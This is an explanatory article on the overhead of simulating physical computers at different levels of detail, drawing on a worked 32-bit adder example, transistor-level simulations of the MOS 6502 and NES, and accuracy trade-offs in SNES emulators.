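# Why simulating a physical computer costs far more than the computation it performs

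## Running a computation and simulating the machine that runs it

A simulation of a machine is a program that works out, moment by moment, what the machine's parts do. Engineers simulate processors before manufacturing them, hobbyists simulate game consoles discontinued decades ago, and neuroscientists simulate nerve cells. The original machine usually has a job, such as adding numbers or drawing a picture on a screen. A modern computer could often do that job with an ordinary program that contains no model of the machine. Both methods can give the same answer, but simulating the machine can take far longer. In an example from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), a laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating every transistor (electronic switch) of a pocket calculator is orders of magnitude slower than a laptop that just multiplies them.

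Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) argue in *When does a physical system compute?* that a physical device computes when a user, not necessarily a human one, relies on it to predict the outcome of an abstract process. To add with a circuit, the user encodes two numbers as voltages, lets the circuit settle, and reads the final voltages back as a number. The encoding matters as much as the electronics, and there can be several for the same object. Horsman and colleagues note that physicists can represent a single rubidium atom as a quantum bit or as a system with many orbitals, depending on the theory they are using. Similarly, people can treat a calculator chip's state as a whole number, a pattern of ones and zeros, or currents in a piece of silicon.

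When a laptop adds two numbers directly, its voltages represent the numbers. When it simulates a calculator adding them, its voltages represent the calculator's voltages, which in turn represent the numbers. Both are computations, but the simulation calculates how the calculator's whole circuit changes over time, in as much detail as the programmer chose to include, and the sum is only a small part of the result. The computer that runs a simulation is called the *host*.

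### Levels of description

The programmer's choice of detail is the *level of description*, meaning the kind of part that the simulation tracks. For a digital chip the usual levels, from the physics up to the task, are these:

- **Atoms and electrons.** The simulation follows the material of the chip itself.
- **Transistors with voltages.** A *circuit-level simulation* solves the equations for the voltages and currents in a circuit over time. The standard program for this is SPICE.
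- **Transistors as switches.** A *switch-level simulation* treats each transistor as an ideal on-off switch and ignores the voltages in between.
- **Logic gates.** A gate is a small group of transistors that turns one or more bits into another bit. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.
- **Instructions.** An *instruction-level emulator* reproduces what each instruction of a processor does ("add these two numbers", "jump to that address") and has no model of the circuits that do it.
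- **The task.** The host produces the required output by whatever method suits it.

Simulating a particular chip as gates or transistors takes a *netlist*, which is a list of the circuit's components and how they connect.

A simulation can skip the lower levels and still get the right answer because of scale separation, as Sandberg and Bostrom explain in a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. When the small, fast events in a system differ from the large, slow ones by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time, the large ones may not depend on the details of the small ones. Their example is electric currents and logic operations in a computer. A bit stays a 1 whether the voltage on the wire is a little high or a little low, so a simulation that tracks only bits will still be right. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting their large-scale motion requires simulating the small scales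 too.

Engineers design digital chips so that the computation is separate from the physical details. In *Transistor level emulation*, a discussion among programmers interested in an old Nintendo console, one contributor responds to a complaint that a switch-level simulator leaves things out. He replies that it also leaves out individual electrons and gamma rays, and that the whole point of digital design is to let designers ignore such details and still get a working device.

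The right level of simulation also depends on what the user wants from it. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that reproducing the result of a calculation may not even require running the original machine's mathematical routines, since the host's processor can do the arithmetic more efficiently. But reproducing an analogue video effect may take a detailed simulation of the electronics, because the voltages are the output.

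### What a simulation costs

Computing power is usually measured in *FLOP/s*, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) put the V100, a data-centre graphics chip of the time, at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

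Carlsmith stresses that FLOP/s is an incomplete measure. A processor sits idle, however high its FLOP/s rating, if it cannot store the data it needs or fetch them quickly enough. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connection strengths. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Another limitation is that FLOP/s counts only floating-point operations, while simulating logic gates takes mostly logical instructions and memory reads and hardly any floating-point arithmetic. Counting every simple instruction as one operation introduces an error of some modest factor, which is tolerable when the computing requirements being compared differ by factors of thousands or millions.

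With operations as the unit, the cost of simulating one second of a machine's life is roughly:

**cost per second = (number of parts) × (updates per part per second) × (operations per update) + (cost of tracking which part affects which)**

Neuroscientists have a published version for networks of neurons that signal each other with brief pulses, or spikes. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, write the cost of one second of biological time as

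c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons and dt is the length of a time step, so N/dt is the number of neuron updates per second, and c_U is the computation needed for one update. The remaining term is the computation needed to track spikes. Each neuron fires F spikes per second, each spike goes to p other neurons, and c_P is the computation needed for each delivery.

Brette and colleagues try this with plausible numbers for the cortex: one spike per second, 10,000 connections per neuron and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. Each neuron then needs 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries per second. An update usually takes much more computation than a delivery, which is little more than one addition, so updates probably account for most of the total. Halving the time step for more precision doubles the number of updates. Replacing a simple neuron model with a complicated one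 raises c_U, and if that model also needs a finer step, the two increases multiply.

The tracking term can matter more than the example suggests. Brette and colleagues consider only parts that interact through discrete events, and they warn that the minimum amount of computation can be much larger when parts influence each other continuously, as neurons with direct electrical connections do. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) study simplified models of the whole brain, where each node stands for a region. They find that extra biological detail inside a node mostly multiplies the computation by a constant, but tracking how every node's fluctuations correlate with every other node's changes how the computation grows as nodes are added.

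A simulation can be *clock-driven*, recomputing every part at every tick, or *event-driven*, recomputing only the parts whose inputs have changed. The event-driven method can save a great deal of computation when most parts are inactive, but it is harder to program and must keep a record of what will change next and when.

The *overhead factor* is the number of operations the host uses to simulate a machine, divided by the number it would need to perform the same computation directly.

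### A 32-bit addition, level by level

Adding two 32-bit whole numbers is a good test case because an ordinary processor does it directly in one instruction, the fewest possible.

The simplest circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers is a *ripple-carry adder*, which works like column addition on paper. Each of the 32 columns has a *full adder*, a small circuit that takes one bit from each number, a and b, plus the carry c from the column to its right, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. The sum is a XOR b XOR c, where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The new carry is (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)). Both formulas use a XOR b, which the circuit computes only once, so five gates (two XORs, two ANDs and an OR) are enough for each column, or 160 for all 32.

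The conventional full adder has 28 transistors (Shams, Darwish and Bayoumi, 2002, *Performance Analysis of Low-Power 1-Bit CMOS Full Adder Cells*), so a 32-bit adder built from 32 of them has 896.

The most efficient gate-level simulation goes through the columns from right to left and computes each gate once, after its inputs are final. This takes 160 gate updates. If each update takes four host operations (read two inputs, combine them, store the result), the total is 640 host operations.

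That simulation computes the correct sum but doesn't model time. In the physical circuit, the carry passes from column to column, so the leftmost column cannot settle until every column to its right has. The longest path is 3 gates through the first column and 2 through each of the other 31, or 65 gate delays. A clock-driven simulation that follows the carry recomputes all 160 gates at each of 65 steps, which is 10,400 updates and about 42,000 operations.

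A switch-level simulation checks 896 transistors at each step. The carry also passes through about 65 stages in the 28-transistor design, so the simulation makes about 58,240 transistor updates. Each update must determine whether the switch is open and which wires it now joins, and a reasonable guess is that this takes ten operations.

A circuit-level simulation models the same 896 transistors but needs time steps much shorter than a gate delay, because it has to trace voltages as they rise and fall. With ten steps per delay, there are 650 steps and 582,400 transistor updates. Calculating a transistor's current from its voltages takes perhaps 100 floating-point operations, and the simulation must also solve the equations that relate the voltages on all the wires.

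| Level of description | Parts | Steps | Part updates | Operations per update (assumed) | Host operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: one add instruction | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Instruction-level emulator | 1 instruction | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Gates, each computed once | 160 | 1 | 160 | 4 | 640 |
| Gates, all recomputed at every gate delay | 160 | 65 | 10,400 | 4 | about 42,000 |
| Transistors as switches | 896 | 65 | 58,240 | 10 | about 580,000 |
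| Transistors with voltages | 896 | 650 | 582,400 | 100 | about 58 million |

Since running the computation directly takes one operation, the last column is also the overhead factor. The numbers of gates and transistors are reliable. The operations per update are rough guesses, and any row could change by a factor of several depending on how carefully the simulator is written. The overhead would still mostly increase from row to row, because a lower level tends to have more parts, shorter steps and more arithmetic per step.

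An event-driven simulation would take far fewer operations than the timed gate-level row shows. Suppose the adder is holding 0 + 0 and the lowest bit of one input changes to 1. The change reaches two gates, and one of them passes it on to two more. No other gate's inputs change, so the simulation makes four gate updates instead of 10,400. A bad case is an adder that holds 32 ones in one input and zero in the other when the zero changes to 1. The carry then runs the full length of the circuit, and the simulation has to recompute 98 gates. Even if the bookkeeping adds 20 operations to each update, the total is only about 2,400, compared with 42,000 for the clock-driven version.

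The overhead factor also depends on the original machine's circuit design. The full-adder designs that Shams and colleagues compare use from 14 to 32 transistors, so a 32-bit adder could have from 448 to 1,024. All of these adders produce the same sums, but a transistor-level simulation of the largest has to update more than twice as many transistors as a simulation of the smallest.

The host has its own adder, with hundreds of transistors or more and a carry that needs time to settle. The carry settles in well under a billionth of a second, and the programmer needs only one instruction for the whole addition. The simulation has to execute instructions to reproduce each physical event that the host's adder goes through during that one instruction.

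### Overhead and slowdown

People who simulate machines tend to report a different number, the *slowdown*, which is how many seconds the simulation takes per second of the real machine's life. It is easy to measure and it matters to anyone waiting for the result, but it mixes the overhead factor with the speeds of the two machines:

**slowdown = overhead factor × (operations per second needed to do the machine's job directly) ÷ (host's operations per second)**

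The switch-level adder has an overhead factor of about 580,000. If the original is an antique that did 1,000 additions per second, simulating one second of its operation takes about 5.8 × 10^8 operations. On a host that performs 10^10 operations per second, the slowdown is about 0.06, meaning that the simulation runs some 17 times faster than the original. If the same circuit sits in a modern chip that does 3 billion additions per second, the slowdown is about 175,000, so the same host needs about two days to simulate one second.

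The overhead factor is 580,000 in both cases. A host can therefore simulate every transistor of a very old machine at the machine's full speed while doing more than half a million times the work that the job requires. A faster host reduces the slowdown but not the overhead factor. We can therefore infer very little about a simulation's efficiency from the fact that it runs in real time, unless we also know the speeds of the original machine and the host.

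The distinction matters for brains because many published figures for "the brain's compute" estimate the compute needed to simulate a brain at some level of description. The figures that Carlsmith cites from Sandberg and Bostrom range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on the level. For the adder, we can calculate the overhead by dividing the number of operations in the simulation by the one instruction that does the same job. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to do a brain's computation directly, so the overhead in these figures is also unknown.

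## The MOS 6502 processor, simulated transistor by transistor

The estimates of computation in the 32-bit adder example were partly guesses. Programmers have written and timed simulators of a complete processor, the MOS 6502, at several levels of detail.

MOS Technology released the 6502 in 1975. It is an 8-bit processor, so it works on whole numbers from 0 to 255 and handles larger numbers in pieces. Its clock usually ran at about a million cycles per second (1 MHz), and most instructions take between two and seven cycles. The chip was cheap and sold widely. Apple, Commodore and Atari built home computers around it, and a variant ran the Nintendo Entertainment System games console.

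### From photographs to a netlist

The 6502's engineers drew its 3,510 transistors by hand, and their paper designs are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011). Programmers knew the chip's instructions well but had no public diagram of the circuit that carried them out. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how the Visual6502 project recovered the circuit from the chip itself.

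They dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid and took 72 photographs of the surface through a microscope, which they combined into one 342-megapixel image. Then they stripped the chip down to its lowest layer and photographed it again. They drew polygons over the two images to mark the conductive silicon, the wires that control the transistors, the metal wiring and the contacts between layers. There is a transistor wherever a control wire crosses conductive silicon, so a program could find every transistor and its connections by checking which polygons overlap.

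The drawing took a month, from 11 November to 12 December 2009, and the simulated processor started up properly two weeks later. The team made eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught all eight while drawing. Members of an earlier project on Intel's 4004 processor had the original manufacturing masks, but they transcribed them into circuit diagrams by hand, which led to mistakes and long debugging.

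The netlist has 1,704 wires, which the project calls *nodes*. NESdev Wiki's *The ChipSim Simulator* gives a sample entry for a transistor: t1, 1608, 657, 349. Node 1608 controls transistor t1, which connects nodes 657 and 349 when it is on. Another file records which nodes have a *pull-up*, a weak permanent connection to the power supply. Some nodes, such as the chip's pins, have names, but the netlist has no information about instructions, registers or arithmetic.

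To test the netlist, the team did the same for the Atari 2600's video chip and simulated the two chips together. Ordinary code replaced the game cartridge and the memory, and the program otherwise only had to flip the clock signal and read the colour and brightness of each dot. In the slides for their talk, James and colleagues show frames of *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* produced this way.

The simulation leaves out most of the physics. A node can only be high, low or floating (cut off from anything that would set its voltage). The wires have no resistance, the nodes have no capacitance and so charge instantly, and signals take no time to travel. The simulation therefore can't predict how fast the real chip could run before it failed, or how much power it would use. A contributor to *Transistor level emulation* doubts that simulating the whole chip's analogue behaviour would be useful.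 He suggests finding the few situations where it matters and simulating only the part of the circuit involved.

### The switch-level algorithm

In the early 1980s, Randal Bryant worked out the theory of treating a chip as a network of switches, according to *Where this sits*, a guide to this kind of simulation. The details below come from *perfect6502* (Steil, Silverman and Silverman, 2010), the C version of the simulator.

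1. The program flips the clock node, from low to high or from high to low, and puts it on a list of nodes to recompute.
2. For each node on the list, the program finds the node's *group*, which is every node that it can reach through transistors that are on. The search stops at ground and at the power supply. Almost everything on the chip connects to these two, so otherwise separate groups would merge.
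3. The program gives the whole group one value, because nodes connected by closed switches are electrically a single wire. If the group includes ground, it is low. Failing that, it is high if it includes the power supply, low if something outside the chip is pulling it down, and high if it has a pull-up. If none of these applies, the group is floating, and it is high only if one of its nodes was already high.
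4. Each node whose value has changed switches the transistors it controls, and the program puts the nodes at the ends of those transistors on a new list. A transistor that turns off may have split a group in two, so the program lists both ends. A transistor that turns on has merged its two ends into one group, so one end is enough.
5. The program returns to step 2 with the new list and repeats until the list is empty. It gives up after 100 rounds in case part of the circuit never settles.

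The program also has to supply the memory. It reads the address on the chip's pins, looks it up in an ordinary array, puts the byte on the data pins and lets the circuit settle again. Two flips of the clock make one cycle.

A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1, is a good example because it needs just two transistors and a pull-up. Input A controls a transistor that connects the output to a middle node, M, and input B controls one that connects M to ground. The pull-up connects to the output.

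Suppose A is high and B is low. The first transistor is on and the second is off, so M and the output form a group. The group has a pull-up and no path to ground, so both nodes are high. Now B goes high:

- In the first round, the program recomputes B and finds that it has changed. The second transistor turns on, and M goes on the list.
- In the second round, the program starts from M and reaches the output through one transistor and ground through the other. Ground takes priority, so M and the output both go low.
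- If the output controls any transistors elsewhere on the chip, they now switch, and there is a third round. Otherwise the list is empty and the gate has settled.

The output is 0 when both inputs are 1, as it should be, although the program has no rule for NAND.

If B then goes low, the group loses its path to ground and the pull-up makes both nodes high again. If A goes low after that, the first transistor turns off and leaves M floating, connected to nothing, so M stays high. On a real chip, M would stay high because of the electric charge left on it, and the 6502's designers used such stored charge to hold data briefly. The real charge leaks away, but the simulated node keeps its value until something changes it.

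Step 3 also relies on a guess about physics. When a transistor connects two floating nodes, one high and one low, the voltage in the real chip depends on how much charge each node can hold. *perfect6502* doesn't model capacitance, so it always sets both high.

### How much work one clock cycle takes

Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, measured what the algorithm does on real programs. The circuit needs 10 to 18 rounds to settle after each flip of the clock. Most groups have one to three nodes, and he never saw one with more than seven. His log has about 46,000 groups for 80 to 90 clock cycles, which works out at more than 500 groups per cycle. (He gives the average as 260 per cycle, which matches the log only if he was counting half-cycles.)

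The algorithm is event-driven. A clock-driven version would check all 3,510 transistors in each of the 14 rounds per half-cycle, or about 98,000 transistor updates per clock cycle. The event-driven version still does some unnecessary work. In the companion paper *Visualizing CPU Microarchitecture*, Wojtowicz (2015) found that about 10% of the nodes change in a typical cycle, but the simulator recomputes about five times that many.

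### Measured speeds

The table gives speeds in simulated clock cycles per second. The real chip's speed would be about 1 MHz.

| Simulator | What it simulates | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser version with animation, 2010 | Transistors as switches | about 1 Hz |
| Python version | Transistors as switches | about 55 Hz |
| Browser version without animation, 2011 | Transistors as switches | 250 Hz |
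| First C version, 2010 | Transistors as switches | about 1 kHz |
| Wojtowicz's Java version, before and after optimisation | Transistors as switches | 0.9 kHz and 3.2 kHz |
| *perfect6502*, 2020 | Transistors as switches | about 33 kHz |
| *beebjit* | Instructions | 12 to 15 GHz |

The first four speeds come from NESdev Wiki's *6502*, which hosts the Visual6502 project's own notes. The animated version was slow partly because the browser had to redraw the chip. According to Steil, *perfect6502* running on a high-end processor of 2020 reaches 1/30 of the speed of a 1 MHz 6502.

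All six switch-level programs use essentially the same algorithm, but the fastest is more than 30 times as fast as the first C version, partly because of faster computers and partly because of better code. Wojtowicz went from 0.9 to 3.2 kHz on a single machine by replacing a function that called itself with a loop, no longer clearing large arrays that were mostly empty, and working out each group's value while collecting its nodes. Steil's version was five times faster in 2020 than in 2014, which he attributes to faster processors.

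### The overhead factor

If *perfect6502* runs at 1/30 of 1 MHz on a 4 GHz processor, each simulated clock cycle takes about 120,000 host cycles. Steil doesn't name his processor, and the figure would be 90,000 at 3 GHz or 150,000 at 5 GHz. With some 500 groups per simulated cycle, the 4 GHz host would spend roughly 240 cycles on each group, looking up the transistors attached to each node, checking which are on, following them to other nodes, and recording what changed.

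An instruction-level emulator does much less work than a transistor-level simulation. In *cycle stepped 6502*, floooh (2019) describes his emulator, which reads the next instruction's code from memory and jumps to a short piece of code for that instruction. Loading a number into register A takes two clock cycles, and each cycle has its own piece of code. In the first cycle, the emulator puts the number's address on the simulated pins and adds one to the program counter. In the second, it copies the number into a variable representing A, updates a flag that records whether the number is zero, and requests the next instruction. This version reproduces the signals on the chip's pins in every clock cycle, and a reasonable guess is that each simulated cycle takes 10 to 30 cycles on the host.

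The fastest emulators avoid most of that work too. Evans's *beebjit* emulates the BBC Micro, a British home computer that used a 6502. It translates blocks of 6502 instructions into host instructions and runs those directly. It can also merge instructions. The 6502 can shift a number by only one place at a time, so programs often contain three shifts in a row, which *beebjit* turns into one host instruction. On a host with a top clock speed of 4.5 GHz, it has run two speed tests written in BASIC as fast as a 15 GHz 6502 would, using about 0.3 host cycles per 6502 cycle. Over the whole set of tests, it ran as fast as a 6502 at more than 12 GHz. These speeds are possible because a 6502 instruction takes at least two cycles, while a modern processor can complete several instructions in one.

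The overhead factor depends on which job the host would otherwise do directly. The table assumes 120,000 host cycles per simulated cycle.

| Job | 6502 cycles | Host cycles to do it directly | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the signals on the pins for one cycle | 1 | 10 to 30 (guess) | 4,000 to 12,000 |
| Get the results of a 6502 program, using *beebjit* | 1 | about 0.3 | about 400,000 |
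| Add two 32-bit numbers | 38 | 1 | about 4.6 million |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | about 140 | 1 | about 17 million |

The last two rows are calculations. To add two 32-bit numbers, a 6502 program clears the carry, then loads, adds and stores each of the four bytes in turn, which takes 38 cycles. Simulating those cycles takes about eight times the 580,000 operations estimated for a switch-level simulation of a 32-bit adder alone, because *perfect6502* has to simulate the whole processor, including the parts that fetch and decode each instruction. The 6502 has no multiply instruction, so a program multiplies by shifting and adding eight times, which takes 15 to 20 cycles each time.

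The figure of 400,000 is the best supported, because people have measured both of the speeds used to calculate it. It could easily be several times too high or too low. *beebjit* is slower on games, where it must keep the processor in step with the video and timing chips, though it still runs in the gigahertz range. At 1 GHz the factor would be about 30,000. Switch-level simulators could also become faster, since Wojtowicz's measurements suggest that much of their work is avoidable.

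The overhead is also uncertain because the host's capacity can be counted in different ways. Contributors to the NESdev Wiki guessed that the computer running the 1 kHz C version was two million times faster than the original chip, which would imply an overhead factor of two billion. They may have been counting all of the computer's cores and their ability to process many numbers at once. A program that follows wires one after another on a single core can't use either, so the cycles of one core are a better measure of the computation the simulation uses.

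The slowdown, meanwhile, is only 30, because the host's clock is thousands of times faster than the 6502's.

### Behaviour that nobody had to understand

This extra computation lets the user observe the chip's behaviour without having to work it out. A 6502 instruction begins with one byte, so there are 256 possible codes, and MOS Technology defined only 151 of them. The other 105 still do something when a program uses them, because the wiring responds to any code. Some of the results are useful, and some programmers relied on them. Steil wrote tests that fed all 256 codes to *perfect6502* and recorded each instruction's length, timing, memory accesses and the registers it used. According to NESdev Wiki's *6502 all 256 Opcodes*, the run takes about three minutes.

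Anyone writing an instruction-level emulator has to discover each oddity and write code for it. floooh gives the example of interrupts, which are signals from another chip that make the processor pause its current program and run a special routine. The 6502 responds at the end of the current instruction, but only if the signal arrives at least two cycles earlier, or one cycle earlier for some branch instructions. A second kind of interrupt can also take over while the processor is still responding to the first. A switch-level simulation reproduces all of this with no extra code, since the timing follows from the wiring.

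Whether this kind of accuracy matters depends on the software. An arcade machine emulator only has to run one game, so floooh thinks it can take many shortcuts. Hobbyists' demonstration programs for the Commodore 64 exploit quirks of the hardware down to the clock cycle, so they will fail on a less accurate emulator.

According to James and colleagues, making an emulator more accurate takes increasingly complicated code, while making a simulation more accurate takes only more polygons. Steil recommends running an emulator side by side with *perfect6502* to find the emulator's bugs. Neuroscientists have also tried out their data analysis methods on the simulated chip.

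The simulation is exact only within the limits of its model. A few undefined opcodes connect parts of the chip in ways its designers never intended, and the result depends on real voltages. A model whose nodes can only be high, low or floating may get these opcodes wrong. The netlist also describes only one revision of the chip, the 6502D, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the faulty rotate instruction of early 6502s.

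### Replicas in hardware

A simulation on an ordinary computer uses instructions to update the transistors a few at a time. In a physical 6502, the transistors all respond at once, without instructions to update them.

Eric Schlaepfer, working with the company Evil Mad Scientist Laboratories, built a copy of the 6502 from separate transistors on a 12-by-15-inch circuit board, about 7,000 times the area of the original chip. *The MOnSter 6502* has 3,218 transistors, plus 1,019 resistors in place of the original's pull-ups, and it runs real programs such as BASIC. Its top speed is about 50 kHz, or 1/20 of the original's. A transistor switches only when enough charge has built up on its control terminal, and the terminals on these transistors take longer to charge because they have much more capacitance than those on the chip. Capacitance is the main limit on the replica's speed, but the switch-level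 simulation leaves it out.

*perfect6502* runs at about 33 kHz because it takes about 120,000 host cycles to simulate each 6502 cycle. The replica is not much faster, but its speed is limited by its large transistors.

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip full of small logic circuits that the user can configure and connect. Peter Monta converted most of the Visual6502 netlist into logic gates and storage elements for an FPGA, and represented the rest with rough 6-bit values for voltages and currents. According to the NESdev Wiki, his version runs at the original's speed of 1 MHz, or slightly faster, on an FPGA with a clock of about 50 MHz. That is about 50 FPGA cycles per simulated cycle. A software simulation of the same design on an ordinary computer ran at about 4 kHz. The FPGA was therefore about 250 times faster, even though a desktop computer's clock runs some 60 times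 faster than the FPGA's. Both have to update the gates, but the FPGA updates many of them in each clock cycle.

Monta used his FPGA to replace the processor in an Atari 2600, where it ran *Space Invaders*. Another programmer, Ingo Korb, tested one in a Commodore disk drive. It passed the tests for every official instruction but failed those for 16 of the undefined ones, which depend on analogue behaviour. Both kinds of replica also have timing problems with other old hardware. The MOnSter 6502 is too slow to run an Apple II, which derives its video signal from the processor's clock. Korb's FPGA worked in a clone of the Apple IIe but not in an Apple II Europlus, probably because his adjustments to the clock signal couldn't make up for the slow memory.

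An FPGA can also hold a processor that executes 6502 instructions without copying the original's transistors. e-basteln describes one, the 65F02, that fits into the socket of an old computer and runs at 100 MHz, about 100 times faster than Monta's version.

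## Game consoles at rising levels of fidelity

Hobbyists have written emulators for Nintendo's consoles since the 1990s. Some wanted to play old games on cheap computers, and others wanted to copy the hardware as exactly as possible. They all emulated the same few machines, so comparing the speeds of their programs shows how fast the computation grows as the emulation becomes more faithful.

### The Super Nintendo

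The Super Nintendo (SNES) of 1990 has a main processor, an audio processor and two video chips that all run simultaneously. ZSNES, a popular early emulator, could play some SNES games at full speed on a 233 MHz Pentium II, usually by sacrificing accuracy, according to *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026). In 2004, a programmer known as byuu, and later as Near, started a rival emulator called bsnes to reproduce the hardware accurately. It needed a 2 to 3 GHz processor, depending on the game, according to Near's Ars Technica article *Accuracy takes power* (2011). The article also gives a figure of 25 MHz for emulators of the 1990s, but that was the requirement for Nesticle, which emulated the older and simpler Nintendo Entertainment System (NES).

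Much of the extra computation in bsnes goes to keeping the emulated chips synchronized. A program on one processor core can't run four chips at once, so it emulates one for a while, then switches to another. It has to switch often enough that no chip uses out-of-date information about the others. In the cost formula for simulations, this work falls under the term for tracking which part affects which.

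The video chips are the hardest to keep in step because they draw each horizontal line of the picture dot by dot while the main processor constantly checks how far they have got. In 2007, bsnes and every other SNES emulator drew a whole line at once instead. According to Near's *State of Emulation II* (near.sh, 2007), drawing line by line takes about 15,750 steps per second, while following the video chips clock by clock would take about 10.75 million. On a mid-range Pentium IV, just switching back and forth that often would take 1.2 seconds for every second of play, before the program had calculated anything about the chips. The main processor and the audio processor can run out of step for longer, so they need only about 20,000 switches per second.

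The shortcut worked only with careful tuning. bsnes drew each line when the real chips would have reached clock cycle 512 of that line. Drawing it two cycles earlier broke the game *Battle Blaze*, and drawing it four cycles later broke another game.

### What the player gets for it

Most games run acceptably even when the timing is off by as much as 20%, according to Ars Technica. *Speedy Gonzales*, however, freezes in stage 6-1 when the player presses a required switch, unless the emulator reproduces a rare hardware quirk. The game takes two to three hours to finish and has no way to save. In *Air Strike Patrol*, the shadow under the player's aircraft shows where bombs will land. The game draws it by changing the video settings partway through a line, so an emulator that draws whole lines at once leaves it out. Other differences are cosmetic. In ZSNES, the spinning triangles that open a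 *Zelda* game stop too soon because the emulated processor runs over 40% too fast.

Accuracy also matters to people who write new software for the console. The real SNES ignores writes to video memory while the chips are drawing the picture, but a popular emulator allowed them. Several fan translations that worked on that emulator had invisible text on a real console.

Near's 2011 rule of thumb was that making an emulator twice as accurate makes it roughly twice as slow. The earlier article describes something steeper. Giving up a little speed at first makes many more games work, but later improvements take more and more computation and fix less and less. By August 2007, testers had tried every commercial SNES game on bsnes, and Near had fixed every bug they found. Near expected the next step, drawing the picture clock by clock, to raise the requirements tenfold without fixing a single game.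 (The missing shadow in *Air Strike Patrol* had probably escaped notice. The 2011 article admits that it is easy to overlook.)

Near wrote the clock-by-clock version anyway. In *Edge of Emulation* (near.sh, 2020), Near could still name only one game, *Air Strike Patrol*, that deliberately relies on changes in the middle of a line. By then, bsnes used the line-by-line method by default for most games, because it was much faster and players couldn't tell the difference.

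### Skipping the instructions

An emulator can also save computation by ignoring the original instructions. Some SNES cartridges contain an extra chip with its own fixed program. An emulator can run that program one instruction at a time, or it can skip the program and carry out each command with its own code. In the example from byuunews' *snes coprocessors future has arrived* (2012), the emulator interprets "command 7" as "calculate the distance of two objects in 3D space" and does the calculation its own way. Programmers call this *high-level emulation*, and byuunews calls it the main reason that modern computers can emulate consoles later than the SNES at full speed.

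A Nintendo 64 game sends a graphics chip commands to draw shapes, and an emulator can pass these commands to the host's own graphics card. UltraHLE, an early Nintendo 64 emulator, worked this way and needed only a 350 MHz Pentium II. The accurate NES emulators of 2011 needed 800 MHz or more, so emulating *Super Mario 64*, a three-dimensional game from 1996, took less processing power than accurately emulating the original *Mario Bros.* But an emulator's developers have to work out what every command means, and mistakes break games. The only official release of UltraHLE ran just two games, with many adjustments specific to each.

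### The NES, transistor by transistor

Other programmers simulated a whole NES from its netlists. The console has two main chips. The 2A03 contains a modified 6502 processor and the sound circuits, and the 2C02 draws the picture. In the thread *Visual Nes*, a programmer reported in 2017 that both chips ran in one simulation, which should produce about one frame (a still picture) per minute. At that speed, an hour of simulation would give about one second of play. MetalNES, one of the slowest NES emulators, followed in 2022 and added the supporting chips on the circuit board. Its author, Icer Addis, had also written Nesticle, one of the fastest NES emulators.

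AprVisual, a project by the Taiwanese researcher Ying-Wei Li, is a faster descendant of MetalNES. It uses the same event-driven method as the 6502 simulators. After merging wires that are always connected and removing transistors that can never switch on, it simulates 26,775 transistors and 14,723 nodes. The two main chips account for about 98% of the transistors. The program represents memory cells as ordinary arrays, since simulating them would add hundreds of thousands of transistors.

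AprVisual's speed is measured in half-cycles, each of which is one flip of the console's master clock. A real NES runs 42,954,552 half-cycles per second and takes 714,736 to produce each frame. In May 2026, AprVisual ran about 72,000 per second on one core of an ordinary desktop processor, which was about 600 times slower than a real NES and took about 10 seconds per frame. *Pruning the Unchangeable* (Li, 2026) reports a later speed of about 136,000 half-cycles per second, which is 316 times slower than a real NES and takes 5.3 seconds per frame.

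The next table compares AprVisual with the instruction-level NES emulators in Near's 2011 article. The last column shows host clock cycles per frame, calculated as the processor speed each emulator needs divided by the console's 60 frames per second. For AprVisual, the figure is 5.3 seconds per frame multiplied by the host's top clock speed of 4.4 GHz.

| Program | What it reproduces | Host cycles per frame |
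|---|---|---|
| Nesticle (25 MHz) | Instructions, with loose timing | about 0.4 million |
| Nestopia (800 MHz) | Instructions, with close timing | about 13 million |
| Nintendulator (1.6 GHz) | Instructions, with close timing | about 27 million |
| AprVisual, June 2026 | Transistors as switches | about 23 billion |

AprVisual uses around 900 times as many host cycles as Nintendulator and 55,000 times as many as Nesticle. The gap in computation is probably larger, because a modern processor can do more per cycle than a 1990s processor could. These ratios are also smaller than the overhead factor, since even in Nesticle most of the computation goes to imitating a processor that a modern version of the game wouldn't need.

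### Speed-ups that made it slower

Li used an AI system to propose, write and time dozens of ways to make the simulation faster. Most made it slower, including the ones programmers usually suggest first.

| Change | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Recompute every node at every half-cycle | about 121 times slower |
| Run the two chips on two threads | about 15 times slower |
| Run the simulation on a graphics processor | about 11 times slower |
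| Convert the netlist to logic and generate a program from it | 3 to 6 times slower |
| Convert the netlist to logic and interpret it | 2.5% slower |

Recomputing every node is wasteful because few of them change at a time. Li counted about 418 node updates per half-cycle, while a single pass over all 14,723 nodes makes about 35 times as many, and the circuit needs several passes to settle.

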